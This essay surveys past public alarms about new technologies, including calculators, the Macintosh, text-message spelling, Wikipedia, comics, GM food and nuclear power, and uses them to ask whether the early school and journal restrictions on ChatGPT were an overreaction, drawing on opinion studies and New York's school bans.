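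Exam boards turned this balance into formal rules. The SAT, the main American college-entrance test, began allowing calculators in 1994. In England, pupils who take the GCSE mathematics exam at 16 sit one paper without a calculator and two with one. The Advanced Placement calculus exam, which American students take for college credit, also allows calculators in some parts but not others. Since the 1990s, some rules have become stricter and others looser. England removed calculators from its national tests for 11-year-olds in 2014. The SAT added a no-calculator section in 2016 but dropped it when the test went digital in 2023 and 2024.

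Defenders of generative AI have often pointed to this history. After ChatGPT appeared, the College Board, which runs the SAT, republished *Living in a Mathematical World*, its 1991 defence of classroom calculators. Whether or not the comparison holds, schools still have students work without calculators some of the time.

### Word processors and the "sloppy" Macintosh

Teachers mostly welcomed word processors, and some expected too much of them. Students at Dartmouth College believed that personal computers improved their academic work, but *What difference does a Mac make?* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1986) reported that a 1984–85 study found little difference in grades between students who owned an Apple Macintosh and those who did not. In *Revision and writing quality of seventh graders*, pupils who wrote six compositions on a computer over six weeks produced work no better or worse than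 that of pupils who used pen and paper.

The best-known alarm concerned the Macintosh. In January 1990 the magazine *Academic Computing* published an article by Marcia Peoples Halio, the assistant director of the writing programme at the University of Delaware. *Student Writing* (Halio, 1990) compared first-year students who wrote on a Macintosh, with its mouse, icons and choice of typefaces, with students who typed commands into an IBM machine.

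Halio first taught a Macintosh class in 1987, and said she had never seen "such a sloppy bunch of papers" in twelve years. The students misspelled words and wrote about fast food and dating, whereas her IBM students had written about capital punishment and nuclear war. She later asked five instructors who taught both kinds of class whether they had noticed a difference in the writing, and all four who replied said yes. Then she ran twenty randomly chosen essays through a program that analyses style.

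| Measure | Macintosh | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Complex sentences | 30% | 49.5% |
| Average sentence length | 16.3 words | 22.6 words |
| Readability (US school grade) | 7.95 | 12.1 |
| Misspellings per essay | 15 | 4 |

These four gaps are large but not independent. The readability score (the Kincaid formula) adds 0.39 of a grade for every extra word in the average sentence, so the 6.3-word difference accounts for about 2.5 of the 4.15 grades between the groups. A low score means only that the prose is easy to read, which many editors would call a virtue, but the misspellings are harder to excuse.

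Halio suggested that students saw the Macintosh as a toy. They had named the printers in the Macintosh laboratory Happy, Doc, Dopey, Grumpy and Bashful, while nothing in the IBM laboratory had a nickname. She wondered whether a machine could be "too easy, too playful" for immature writers and might hold back their development.

Other academics attacked the study within weeks. Davida Charney, who taught English at Penn State, pointed out in *machined writing, cont* (Charney, 1990) that the students had picked their own classes. Weaker writers might have chosen the Macintosh because it was said to be easy. Halio had not compared the two groups' average grades or verbal test scores, and had said only that both groups fell into the university's middle band for writing ability. Daniel Atkinson, a biochemist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in a letter to *Academic Computing*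 that if the Macintosh students chose sillier topics, they did so before they started typing, so the machine could hardly be the cause. *Academic Computing* never answered the letter, and a colleague circulated it to an email list for humanities scholars in *Halio again* (Kessler and Atkinson, 1990).

Halio answered part of this in a letter quoted in Heim and Hoyt (1990), *Halio again; Writing on Macs vs. PCs*. She wrote that 75 per cent of students in a later survey had not noticed they were signing up for a computer class, and had chosen by time of day or for some other reason. That weakens the suggestion that frivolous students flocked to the Macintosh, but it does not support her claim that the groups were random. A quarter had noticed, and classes that meet at different hours can attract different people. Twenty essays was also a very small sample.

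Newspapers were more receptive to Halio's claim than academics were. Pessimists Archive's *When the Mac Ruined Writing* traces the coverage from the *San Jose Mercury News*, which suggested that icons and fonts might switch off the brain's creative abilities, to the *New York Times*, which said in 1992 that no study had yet refuted Halio. *Computers and Composition* had published a rebuttal by Steven Youra in 1990. A 1991 *Chicago Tribune* column called the debate moot because every computer would soon have icons and a mouse.

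Tony Dierckins repeated the comparison in 1994 with argumentative essays and research papers. According to the abstract, reproduced in Precarious Pedagogy's *Computers and Composition 91-94* (2012), the differences were too small to justify the claim that the graphical interface affected students' writing. Dierckins added that computers were changing so fast that any measurement might be out of date by the time it was published. The warning thus went largely unrefuted for four years and then stopped mattering, because the plain command-line machine Halio preferred was disappearing.

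Spelling checkers raised a narrower worry, that writers would trust the software instead of reading their own work. *Does Spell-Checking Software Need a Warning Label?* (Galletta et al., 2005) provides some evidence for this. Students proofread a business letter, and those with strong verbal skills missed more errors when the software was marking the text than when it was switched off. Schools continued to test spelling without the checker but did not ban it from coursework.

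### Text-message spelling

Alarm about abbreviations such as "gr8" and "c u l8r" began soon after teenagers got mobile phones. In 2003 British newspapers reported that a 13-year-old girl in Scotland had handed in an essay about her summer holidays in text-message shorthand, and media around the world repeated the story. Four years later the broadcaster John Humphrys wrote a *Daily Mail* article comparing texters to Genghis Khan.

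Crispin Thurlow's *From Statistical Panic to Moral Panic* (2006) examined 101 articles about young people's digital language that English-language newspapers and magazines had published between 2001 and 2005. It found that journalists exaggerated how much this language differed from ordinary writing and blamed it for falling standards of literacy with little evidence. Cohen thought counting could sometimes be enough to show exaggeration, and in this case it is. An earlier study by Thurlow and Alex Brown found that abbreviations made up less than a fifth of the content of 544 messages from students in Cardiff.

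People exaggerated how much children abbreviated in text messages, but the abbreviations could still have been harmful. Plester, Wood and Joshi (2009) asked 88 British children aged 10 to 12 to write text messages for imaginary situations. Those who used more abbreviations tended to be better readers, perhaps because a child has to know how a word sounds to shorten it to "nite" or "2day". That was a correlation, so Wood and colleagues (2011) ran a trial with 114 children aged nine and ten who had never owned a phone. Some received one for texting at weekends and during a school holiday. After ten weeks, their reading and spelling were no worse than the other children's.

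Cingel and Sundar (2012) found that American pupils in Grades 6 to 8 who used more text-message shorthand did worse on a grammar test, though their survey could not show whether the shorthand caused the lower scores. Overall, there is little evidence that texting ruined children's literacy, but a ten-week trial cannot rule out a small effect over several years.

In 2006 New Zealand's examination authority said that markers could give credit for an answer in text-message shorthand if it clearly showed the required understanding, except where the paper tested the use of English. Outside examinations, people kept abbreviating in messages and spelling normally in job applications, much as they had always spoken differently to friends and employers.

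### Wikipedia in the university

Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that almost anyone can edit, started in 2001. Critics objected that readers could not know who had written an article or whether that person knew anything about the subject. In 2005 the American journalist John Seigenthaler discovered that his Wikipedia biography had falsely linked him to the Kennedy assassinations for about four months.

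A few weeks later *Nature* published *Internet Encyclopaedias Go Head to Head* (Giles, 2005), which compared Wikipedia with *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Experts reviewed pairs of articles on scientific subjects without being told which encyclopedia each came from. In the 42 usable reviews, they found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. They also found 162 smaller mistakes, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or roughly four per Wikipedia article and three per *Britannica* article.

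In *Nature*'s comparison, Wikipedia had nearly a third more of the smaller faults than *Britannica*, though people often cite the study as proof that the two were equally reliable. *Britannica* published a long rebuttal in 2006, complaining that reviewers had received extracts and edited text rather than its full articles, but *Nature* stood by its findings. The comparison covered only science, where Wikipedia had many expert volunteers, so it established little about history or biography.

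The best-known restriction on Wikipedia came from the history department at Middlebury College in Vermont, which voted in January 2007 that students could not cite it in their work and would be responsible for any errors they took from it. About half a dozen students in a class on Japan had written in an examination that Jesuits supported the Shimabara Rebellion of 1637–38, and their teacher, Neil Waters, traced the error to Wikipedia.

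The department had not forbidden students to read Wikipedia, although newspapers called the rule a ban. It acknowledged in its policy that an article could lead students to sources they could cite. Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, agreed with the rule and said that university students should not cite *Britannica* either. The restriction therefore applied an old convention about encyclopedias to a new one. It inconvenienced students little, so it is hard to call it an overreaction.

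Academics' opinion of Wikipedia seems to have softened. Soules (2015) surveyed teachers in the California State University system and concluded that their view of it had become more favourable and that some now set assignments involving it. Aibar and colleagues (2015) surveyed 913 academics at two universities in Catalonia. Most used Wikipedia regularly and thought fairly well of it, but few used it in their teaching, and their colleagues' perceived opinion of it influenced them. Private use was therefore far more common than public approval. Neither survey followed the same people over time, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

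### Permitted for one purpose, forbidden for another

Most of these disputes ended with people accepting the technology for some uses but not others, and both sides got part of what they wanted. The table gives approximate dates. Formal bans were rarer than popular histories suggest, so if there was no ban, the count starts from the first restriction by custom or the first prominent warning.

| Case | Starting point | Turning point | Practice today | Years to a settled rule |
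|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | State Department keeps to handwriting after acquiring a machine, 1889–92 | Its clerks switch to typing, 1898–1903 | Typing for almost everything, handwriting for condolences and thanks | 6 to 14 for diplomatic files, much longer for private letters |
| Calculator | Majority opposes a calculator for every Grade 7 pupil, 1974 | NCTM backs use at all levels, 1986; SAT admits calculators, 1994 | Allowed in some examination papers and not in others | About 20 for older pupils; unsettled for young children |
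| Word processor | Halio's warning about the Macintosh, 1990 | Dierckins's replication, 1994 | Normal for coursework; many examinations still by hand | About 4, with no ban |
| Text-message spelling | Press alarm, from about 2001 | New Zealand's marking rule, 2006 | Normal in messages, wrong in formal writing | About 5, with no new ban |
| Wikipedia | Middlebury's citation rule, 2007 | None needed | Students read it but do not cite it | 0, because the first rule was the lasting one |

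Averaging these durations would not give a reliable forecast, because they measure different things. It took four years for someone to repeat Halio's study and twenty for a large examination to change its rules. Several of the figures also depend on the choice of starting point. Some schools banned ChatGPT within weeks of its release, far sooner than anyone made a formal rule about the typewriter or the calculator, so the starting point for ChatGPT is unusually early.

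People accepted these tools when they wanted only the result, such as a legible contract, the total of a restaurant bill or a quick fact, but restricted them when the work also served as evidence about the person who did it. An examiner wants to know whether a pupil can multiply, a widow whether a friend took the trouble to write, and a historian whether a student has checked a claim against a source that someone takes responsibility for. These restrictions have lasted even where the tool is excellent. Some arithmetic exams still bar calculators, for example, even though calculators get the sums right.

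## Why do some alarms fade while others last?

An alarm can fade because people develop rules and manners, such as allowing a calculator in one examination paper but not the next. There are at least five other reasons, and only one of the six requires the fear to have been mistaken.

| Why the alarm fades | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| The feared harm fails to appear | Use rises, measured harm does not, and worry falls as people learn the results |
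| People get used to the technology | The same people worry less as they use it, without new evidence about harm |
| Older people die and younger ones reach adulthood (cohort replacement) | Each generation keeps its opinion, and the average shifts slowly |
| Attention moves to something newer | Coverage falls, but people who are asked directly answer much as before |
| Rules and habits reduce the harm | Harm falls after the rule or habit takes hold, and worry falls later |
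| The harm arrives and people accept it | Harm stays high or rises while worry falls |

Text-message spelling roughly fits the first row, since researchers found little of the damage newspapers had predicted. Domestic electricity fits the fifth row. Early wiring did cause fires and electrocutions, but fuses, insulation and wiring codes made both rarer.

People have come to accept the harm cars do. In 1923 about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a device that would limit every car in the city to 25 miles an hour. The motor trade campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it. Traffic still kills about 40,000 Americans a year, but few people now see cars as a menace.

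### Habit and generations

*The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022) reports four studies with 2,454 adults that tested whether people distrust a technology because they remember life without it. The first was an experiment with about 400 people on aerogel, a real but little-known material that is extremely light and porous. Smiley and Fisher told a random half of the participants that aerogel dated from 15 years before their birth, and the other half that it dated from 15 years after. Everyone then rated aerogel's impact on society from −3 to 3.

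People who believed that aerogel existed before they were born rated it 0.25 standard deviations higher. The descriptions differed only in the date, so the date must have made the difference, although it also made aerogel 30 years older in one version than in the other.

The later studies used real inventions, more than 60 according to Nautilus' *Why Are People Biased Against New Technology?* (2022), an interview with Fisher. A person's age when a technology appeared strongly predicted their opinion of it. Fisher said people were more sceptical the later in their lives an invention appeared, with a gradual increase rather than a sharp break at birth.

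The aerogel result may not be reliable. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, repeated the experiment with nearly 400 people and got average ratings of 1.15 and 1.04, an effect of about 0.10 that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error, from −0.10 to 0.30, includes the original figure, so the replication does not refute the first experiment either. About 70 of Wu's participants had already heard of aerogel and may not have believed the date. Both groups' average opinion was favourable, so at most the date made people slightly less keen.

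Even if the pattern is real, it is weak evidence that people get used to things, because Smiley and Fisher compared people of different ages and did not follow anyone over time. If people who remember the world before smartphones remain more critical of them for life, opinion will soften mainly as those people die. Protzko and Schooler, in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, also found that people are less likely to think a technology corrupts the young if they grew up with it.

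Cohort replacement is slow, and simple arithmetic shows how slow. If a share r of adults leaves the population each year and newcomers take their place, average disapproval changes by roughly

r × (disapproval among newcomers − disapproval among those who leave).

Around 1.5 per cent of American adults are replaced each year as people die and others turn 18. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people who die disapprove of something and only 20 per cent of the new adults do. The share of adults who disapprove then falls by 0.6 of a percentage point a year, or six points in a decade. This turnover alone could not explain a fall of 20 points in three years.

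### Losing interest in a problem

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs gave the standard account of how public attention moves on. He called the process the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. At first, a problem alarms only some experts and interest groups. In the second stage, a dramatic event frightens the public, which is also confident that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third, people realise how much a solution would cost, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions of them. Drivers, for instance, cause smog and congestion but do not want to give up their cars.

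Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the subject and others get bored. By then, a newer issue is usually attracting attention. In the last stage, the public returns to the problem only now and then, though the agencies and programmes that governments created at the height of concern usually continue.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. The most likely ones directly hurt only a minority, usually under 15 per cent of the population. They arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting, or no longer are.

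Downs's examples were poverty, racism and pollution, which he considered real and largely unsolved when the public lost interest. He also thought conditions were usually worse before the alarm than during it. His model therefore does not support treating a drop in attention as proof that a fear was unfounded.

Downs based the cycle on his own impressions, so Peters and Hogwood looked for it in US federal government records in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). They coded 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could compare both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after it than before. Reorganisation is only a rough sign of political interest, but the finding supports Downs's view that government activity does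 not return to its earlier level.

Downs's example of a lasting institution was the Office of Economic Opportunity, but Congress replaced it in 1975 and closed its successor in 1981. Head Start, a preschool programme that the office launched, still exists.

Public attention to a problem can also fade while support for addressing it lasts. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, reviewed a decade of polls and found that people had largely stopped naming pollution as one of the country's biggest problems, but that support for protecting the environment had lasted.

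### Radio thrillers

The alarm over radio faded almost entirely because attention moved on. Complaints about children's programmes grew as radios spread through American homes between the wars. Time reported that a group of mothers in Scarsdale, New York, said the programmes "shatter nerves, stimulate emotions of horror, and teach bad grammar". The mothers polled their children, aged 8 to 13, who voted for the thrillers. Dennis reviewed magazines and journals of the 1930s and 1940s in *Chills and thrills* and found that the thrillers were among the most publicised controversies in radio.

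Mary Preston's 1941 study gave the worry some medical authority. Orben reports that the children, aged 6 to 16, tended to be more nervous and fearful, and to have worse health, sleep and eating habits, if they consumed more radio crime and film horror. Preston took this as grounds for serious concern. But a nervous child who sleeps badly may listen to more radio, and later researchers never settled whether the symptoms or the listening came first.

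Familiarity doesn't explain why the worry ended, because radios were already common when Preston published. Generational turnover would have taken much longer. Broadcasters made some concessions, such as the standards for children's programmes that the CBS network announced in 1935, but complaints continued for years afterwards.

The share of American homes with a television rose from about 9 per cent in 1950 to 87 per cent in 1960, and crime drama and its audience moved from radio to television. According to Dennis, critics asked many of the same questions about television that they had asked about radio. Parents had stopped worrying about radio but still worried about violent entertainment.

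### The Comics Code

Comic books were even more popular with children than radio thrillers. In 1953 publishers sold 6.5 comic books per person in the United States, and market surveys found that more than 90 per cent of children read them, according to the University of Illinois' *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*. Crime and horror titles made up between a fifth and a quarter of the total.

Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency in *Seduction of the Innocent*, published in the spring of 1954. That April he told a Senate subcommittee that "Hitler was a beginner compared to the comic-book industry". Another psychiatrist, Lauretta Bender, testified that her young patients had made Superman capes and suffered nothing worse than bumps. Hastings (2022) points out in *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954* that most experts disagreed with Wertham, but many newspapers and parents thought the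 connection between comics and delinquency was obvious.

*Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955), a report by the Senate Judiciary Committee, rejected government censorship. It acknowledged that the subject had been little studied and needed careful research, but concluded that selling crime and horror comics to children on a mass scale was too great a risk for the country to take. It left the industry to address that risk.

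Publishers had already adopted the Comics Code in October 1954. Its 41 provisions banned vampires, werewolves and the walking dead, and forbade any disrespectful picture of police or judges. Reviewers read every comic before it went to press and gave a seal to those that passed. By the end of December, they had ordered changes to 5,656 drawings, a quarter of them to make women look less curvaceous.

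Most wholesalers refused to handle comics without the Code's seal, although the Code was not a law. William Gaines, who published some of the goriest titles, held out briefly and then gave in, but he quarrelled with the reviewers and abandoned comic books for *Mad* magazine in 1955. Several other publishers closed. Nyberg, who wrote a history of the Code, attributes the industry's decline partly to television and to trouble with distribution. Some states also passed laws, including Connecticut, which banned the sale of crime and horror comics to anyone under 18.

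The controversy died down within a few years, but the Code remained in force for decades. Publishers relaxed it in 1971, after Marvel asked for permission to print a Spider-Man story about drug abuse. It began to lose its power when specialist shops started buying from distributors who did not insist on the seal, without anyone having to win the old argument about delinquency. Marvel left in 2001, and the last two publishers, DC and Archie, dropped the seal in 2011, more than 56 years after the industry adopted it.

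The most damaging evidence against Wertham came too late to affect the Code. His papers became widely available to researchers only in 2010. Carol Tilley, who taught librarianship at the University of Illinois, compared his case notes with the book and published the results in 2012. Wertham had presented the words of one 15-year-old, Carlisle, as if they came from five different boys. He had left out Carlisle's remark that films had also taught him about robbery. He blamed comics for the truancy of a girl called Dorothy, whom he had never met, without mentioning her gang membership or reading disability.

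Nyberg thinks people ridicule Wertham unfairly, since his kind of psychiatry examined social influences on behaviour and he used anecdotes because he knew they would impress the public. That is a defence of his approach, but not of his changes to what children had said. The National Archives' *Congress Investigates* notes that critics also complained of inadequate data.

Horror comics are unlikely to have been a main cause of adolescent aggression, because it remained a serious problem after they nearly disappeared following 1954. That is a better argument than Wertham's dishonesty, which does not prove the comics were harmless. The publishers' Code was probably an over-response even given what people knew in 1954, since most experts doubted the harm and the Code affected every reader. Wertham had campaigned to stop sales to children, but the Code required every approved comic to suit the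 youngest reader, which left little for adults.

### Genetically modified food and nuclear power

European opposition to genetically modified (GM) food has lasted much longer than the alarms over radio and comics. Shipments of American GM soya reached Europe in 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Supermarkets soon removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004.

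In 2010 Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey, found that 61 per cent of Europeans disagreed that GM food should be encouraged, while 23 per cent agreed. Seventy per cent called it fundamentally unnatural. George Gaskell and colleagues analysed the surveys back to 1996 and found that support had declined in many countries after more than a decade of argument.

Attention to GM food has fallen since then. In 2010, 66 per cent of Europeans said they were worried about it when interviewers asked about the risk directly. In 2019, only 27 per cent picked it as a concern from a list of food topics. The two questions were different, and people can dislike something without ranking it among their main worries, so these figures don't establish the collapse in opposition that advocates of GM crops sometimes claim. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 20 countries in 2019 and 2020, half of them in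 Europe, a median of 48 per cent thought GM food unsafe and 13 per cent thought it safe.

Scientific reassurance has had little effect on opposition to GM food. In 2016 the American National Academies reviewed some 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that eating GM crops was riskier than eating conventional ones. But some objections do not depend on such evidence. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) surveyed Americans and found that 64 per cent opposed GM food, and that 71 per cent of those opponents said it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits.

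Public support for nuclear power has risen and fallen. In 1975 a Harris poll found that Americans supported building more reactors by 63 per cent to 19. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania followed in 1979, and the far worse one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986. Within weeks of Chernobyl, an ABC News and *Washington Post* poll found that 78 per cent of Americans opposed new plants.

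Since 1994 Gallup has asked a slightly different question: whether people favour nuclear energy as a source of electricity. Support was 57 per cent that year, 46 per cent in 2001, 62 per cent in 2010, 44 per cent in 2016 and 61 per cent in 2025. Gallup linked the low point in 2016 to cheap fuel, which suggests people tolerate reactors more readily when they think they need the energy. About a third of Americans were still opposed after half a century.

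In Germany the rule lasted longer than majority support for it. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, parliament voted to close every nuclear reactor. When the last three shut in April 2023, 59 per cent of Germans polled for the broadcaster ARD said the decision was wrong.

Both technologies raise the possibility of a disaster that is rare, delayed or hard to detect, so an uneventful year does little to reassure people. The psychologist Paul Slovic found in the 1980s that people judge a risk largely by how much they dread it and how unfamiliar it seems, and nuclear power scored near the top on both. Both technologies also had permanent, well-organised opponents, including Greenpeace and the green parties, who kept the subject in public view between scares.

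Ordinary people also had little chance to get used to either one. Electricity from a reactor is the same as any other electricity, and the first GM crops helped farmers control weeds and insects but gave shoppers no benefit they could notice. Once European supermarkets had removed GM ingredients, few customers knowingly ate them. Europeans could easily refuse GM food because they had plenty of other food. Diabetics, by contrast, have used insulin from genetically modified bacteria since 1982 with hardly any public protest.

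The comparison between nuclear power and GM food is limited, because nuclear accidents forced whole towns to evacuate and Chernobyl killed people, while GM food has caused no such disaster. Opposition can evidently last whether or not the feared harm occurs, especially if people see no benefit to themselves and think the technology is wrong in principle.

### What lists of past panics leave out

Lists of old panics about technology are a biased sample. A reader who knows only about novels, radio and comics could easily conclude that such alarms are always false. An article about generative AI on the website of the Genetic Literacy Project, which promotes biotechnology, says that "The tech apocalypse never arrives." Writers compile lists of panics from fears that now look silly, because those amuse readers and support the argument. Warnings that proved right appear in histories of medicine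 and pollution instead.

Leaded petrol is one of those omissions. In 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made tetraethyl lead, an additive that helped engines run smoothly. Newspapers covered the story heavily, and New York City and several other places banned the fuel. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, though it recommended further research. Sales resumed and the press lost interest.

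In 1930, the alarm over leaded petrol would have looked like a panic that had run its course. The United States did not finish removing lead from petrol for road vehicles until 1996. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that childhood exposure to leaded exhaust had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or between two and three points per person.

Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias suggest one reason such an alarm can fade while the harm continues. In a paper summarised by the University of Cambridge, they argue that oil and chemical companies used the slow pace of science to deflect evidence about their products, and that technology companies now do the same.

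Two other kinds of sound warning are easy to overlook. Some technologies disappeared because the critics were right. Shoe shops used X-ray machines to check children's fittings until American states began banning them in the late 1950s, and nobody mocks the people who objected. In other cases governments acted in time, as when they agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The worst never happened, so the warning can look exaggerated to anyone who forgets the treaty.

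An invented example shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose that, of 100 alarms about new technologies, 60 were unfounded and 40 were sound. A writer compiling a history of panics includes 30 of the unfounded alarms but only 2 of the sound ones.

| | Unfounded | Sound | Share unfounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Chance of inclusion | 50% | 5% | |
| Alarms in the history | 30 | 2 | 94% |

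Every case in this history could be accurate, and its readers would still think that 94 per cent of alarms were false when the true figure was 60. In general, if f is the true share of false alarms, and a and b are the chances that the writer includes a false one and a sound one, the share in the book is

f × a ÷ (f × a + (1 − f) × b).

The book gives the correct share of alarms that were unfounded only if unfounded and well-founded alarms were equally likely to be included. If unfounded alarms were ten times as likely to be included, they would make up about 81 per cent of the book's list even if only 30 of the 100 alarms had been unfounded.

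A set of examples can also be biased towards warnings that proved right. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* collects hazards that governments ignored for too long, such as asbestos, and someone who read nothing else would think the critics were always right. Its 2013 volume includes a review by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner of 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment, and they judged that only four really were false alarms. The other 84 warnings were not necessarily correct, because Hansen and Tickner counted some of the risks as still uncertain. A fairer way to estimate how often warnings prove right would be to take every warning about a new technology that newspapers printed in a single year, say 1925, and find out what happened in each case.

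## Was the first response to ChatGPT an overreaction?

Within two months of ChatGPT's release, the largest school district in the United States, the *Science* family of journals, a leading AI conference and the main question-and-answer site for programmers had all restricted it. Three of the four lifted or relaxed their restrictions within about a year, and defenders of generative AI often cite this as proof of a panic. But institutions can adopt good or bad rules whether or not people are alarmed, so whether there was a panic and whether the rules were sensible are separate questions.

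### Looking for a panic in 2023

The most thorough test of the public mood comes from the Netherlands. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT that 11 Dutch news organisations published between January and October 2023. They also surveyed a panel of Dutch adults about ChatGPT in four waves, in January–February, March–April, July–August and September–October. After quality checks, 1,212 people remained in the first wave and 750 in the last.

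If a panic was starting, they reasoned, coverage of ChatGPT should grow, present it as more and more powerful, and turn more negative. Public opinion should move the same way, especially among people who saw the most such coverage.

| Prediction | In the news | Among the public | Effect of seeing more such coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention grows | No: it rose, then fell, with a slight decline overall | Yes: awareness rose from 56% to 88% | People learned of ChatGPT sooner |
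| ChatGPT seems more powerful | No trend | No: a slight decline | None found |
| Views turn more negative | No trend | No: a slight rise in positive views | None found |

To measure the tone of the news, Dubèl and colleagues used software that translated every sentence about ChatGPT into English and labelled it positive, neutral or negative. Each article's score was

(positive sentences − negative sentences) ÷ all sentences about ChatGPT,

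which can range from −1 to 1. On a sample of 100 sentences the labels agreed fairly well with a human coder's. The average score stayed level through the ten months, while the share of negative sentences fell and the share of neutral ones rose. Nobody had an established way to measure how powerful an article made ChatGPT look, so the team used two rough substitutes: how strongly positive or negative the article was, and whether it used more "strong" words than "weak" ones. Neither showed a trend.

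The survey asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether it would make society worse (1) or better (7). The averages in the four waves were 3.58, 3.32, 3.54 and 3.59, slightly below the midpoint of 4. The reported rise in positive views is measured only from the March–April wave onwards, when opinion was at its lowest, because the statistical model takes account of each person's previous answer. Over the whole period, opinion hardly changed. The spring dip may have been due to brief alarm, or to people who had only just heard of ChatGPT and were answering for the first time.

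Dubèl and colleagues found no clear sign of a moral panic. They offered three explanations: ChatGPT mainly affects skilled workers rather than the vulnerable groups that panics usually concern; journalists and politicians have learned to handle new technology more calmly; or the panic had not happened yet, because few children were using chatbots.

The study began after New York's schools and Stack Overflow had already acted, so it missed the earliest reactions. It also measured the general public, but under Goode and Ben-Yehuda's checklist a panic can occur within one part of society. Teachers could have panicked while everyone else was merely curious.

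A smaller Polish study, Sobiech-Buzała's *Will Chat GPT take our jobs?*, reached a similar conclusion by analysing texts rather than polling people. It covered a huge database of Polish news, press articles from January to October 2023, and tweets from May to October. The press articles focused on jobs, regulation, personal data and the reliability of ChatGPT's answers. The tweets were angrier, with words such as "idiocy" and "scandal", and their writers seemed pleased when ChatGPT got something wrong. Some passages matched Cohen's description of a panic, but they were fairly rare and appeared among ordinary discussion. Sobiech-Buzała described the mood as moderate unease with real grounds. The tweet collection contained only 3,664 different words, and the study acknowledged that its material could not show whether people spoke mostly well or mostly badly of AI.

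Alarm was easier to find in English-language coverage of education. For *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, Pedersen (2024) collected articles that mentioned ChatGPT in Canada's *Globe and Mail* and in *The Economist* up to 20 May 2023. Of the 55 that touched on education, 19 contained themes of vulnerability, fear or threats to human existence, and 27 expressed amazement at how much the software could do. Without figures for later months, we can't tell from these counts whether the fear was rising.

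### Warnings from the companies

Pedersen also noticed that some of the loudest alarm came from the people building AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Comic-book publishers gave the Senate no such warning about their comics.

In November 2026, Luccioni and LaCroix argued in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that AI has inverted Cohen's pattern, because company chiefs and investors spread the alarm, and its target is an imaginary all-powerful version of their own product rather than a group of outsiders. They argue that this helps the companies. A product that could destroy the world must be powerful, and therefore worth investing in. Costly safety rules may keep out smaller competitors. And while people argue about extinction, they pay less attention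 to water use, working conditions and copyright.

The theory shows who benefits from the alarm more convincingly than why people voice it. A warning can benefit a company and still be sincere or correct, and independent academics such as Yoshua Bengio signed the same statement. Calling the alarm a panic also requires some estimate of the risk, and experts still disagree widely about that.

It explains even less about the bans of 2022 and 2023. The companies were warning about extinction, while the teachers and editors who restricted ChatGPT were worried about essays, references and wrong answers. The closest thing to a folk devil in the dispute over AI-written text is the cheating student. Luccioni and LaCroix accuse universities of promoting AI in their courses while punishing students who use it for coursework. In their view, administrators treated this use as moral decay when it was partly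 a result of rewarding speed and grades over learning.

### New York's two school bans

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in December 2022. A spokeswoman told Government Technology that schools had asked for the block. When the news came out on 3 January 2023, officials cited harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the content, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*. Education Week (2023) reported that Los Angeles and other large districts also blocked the site.

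Within days of New York City blocking ChatGPT in its schools, Klein (2023), in *New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools*, quoted experts who thought other districts would be making a huge mistake if they did the same. One of them said he understood the "knee-jerk reaction".

On 18 May the schools chancellor, David Banks, announced a change of course in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, using almost the same phrase. He wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. People who call the ban a panic usually quote that line but omit a later one, that "initial caution was justified". Banks also explained that any school had been able to request access from the start to ChatGPT, which the department had put on the same restricted list as YouTube, Netflix and Roblox. Students could also use it at home or on their phones.

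For the next three years, New York seemed to closely follow Grady and Castro's cycle of fright and then acceptance. The district set up an AI policy office. In March 2026, New York City Public Schools published guidance that let teachers use AI to plan lessons and write to parents, but not to decide grades. Even then, a parent representative who welcomed the guidance said that the community did not fully understand how AI worked or what happened to the data it collected.

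Then, on 2 September 2026, a new mayor and chancellor announced a much broader ban. According to NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), no pupil from preschool to Grade 8 (about age 13) may use generative AI in school during the 2026–27 school year. The ban covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the district's pupils. Up to 50,000 high school students can try five approved tools under a teacher's supervision, and there are exceptions for pupils with disabilities and those learning English. Los Angeles went further the same day and suspended student use on the district's devices in every grade, according to Klein's *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (2026).

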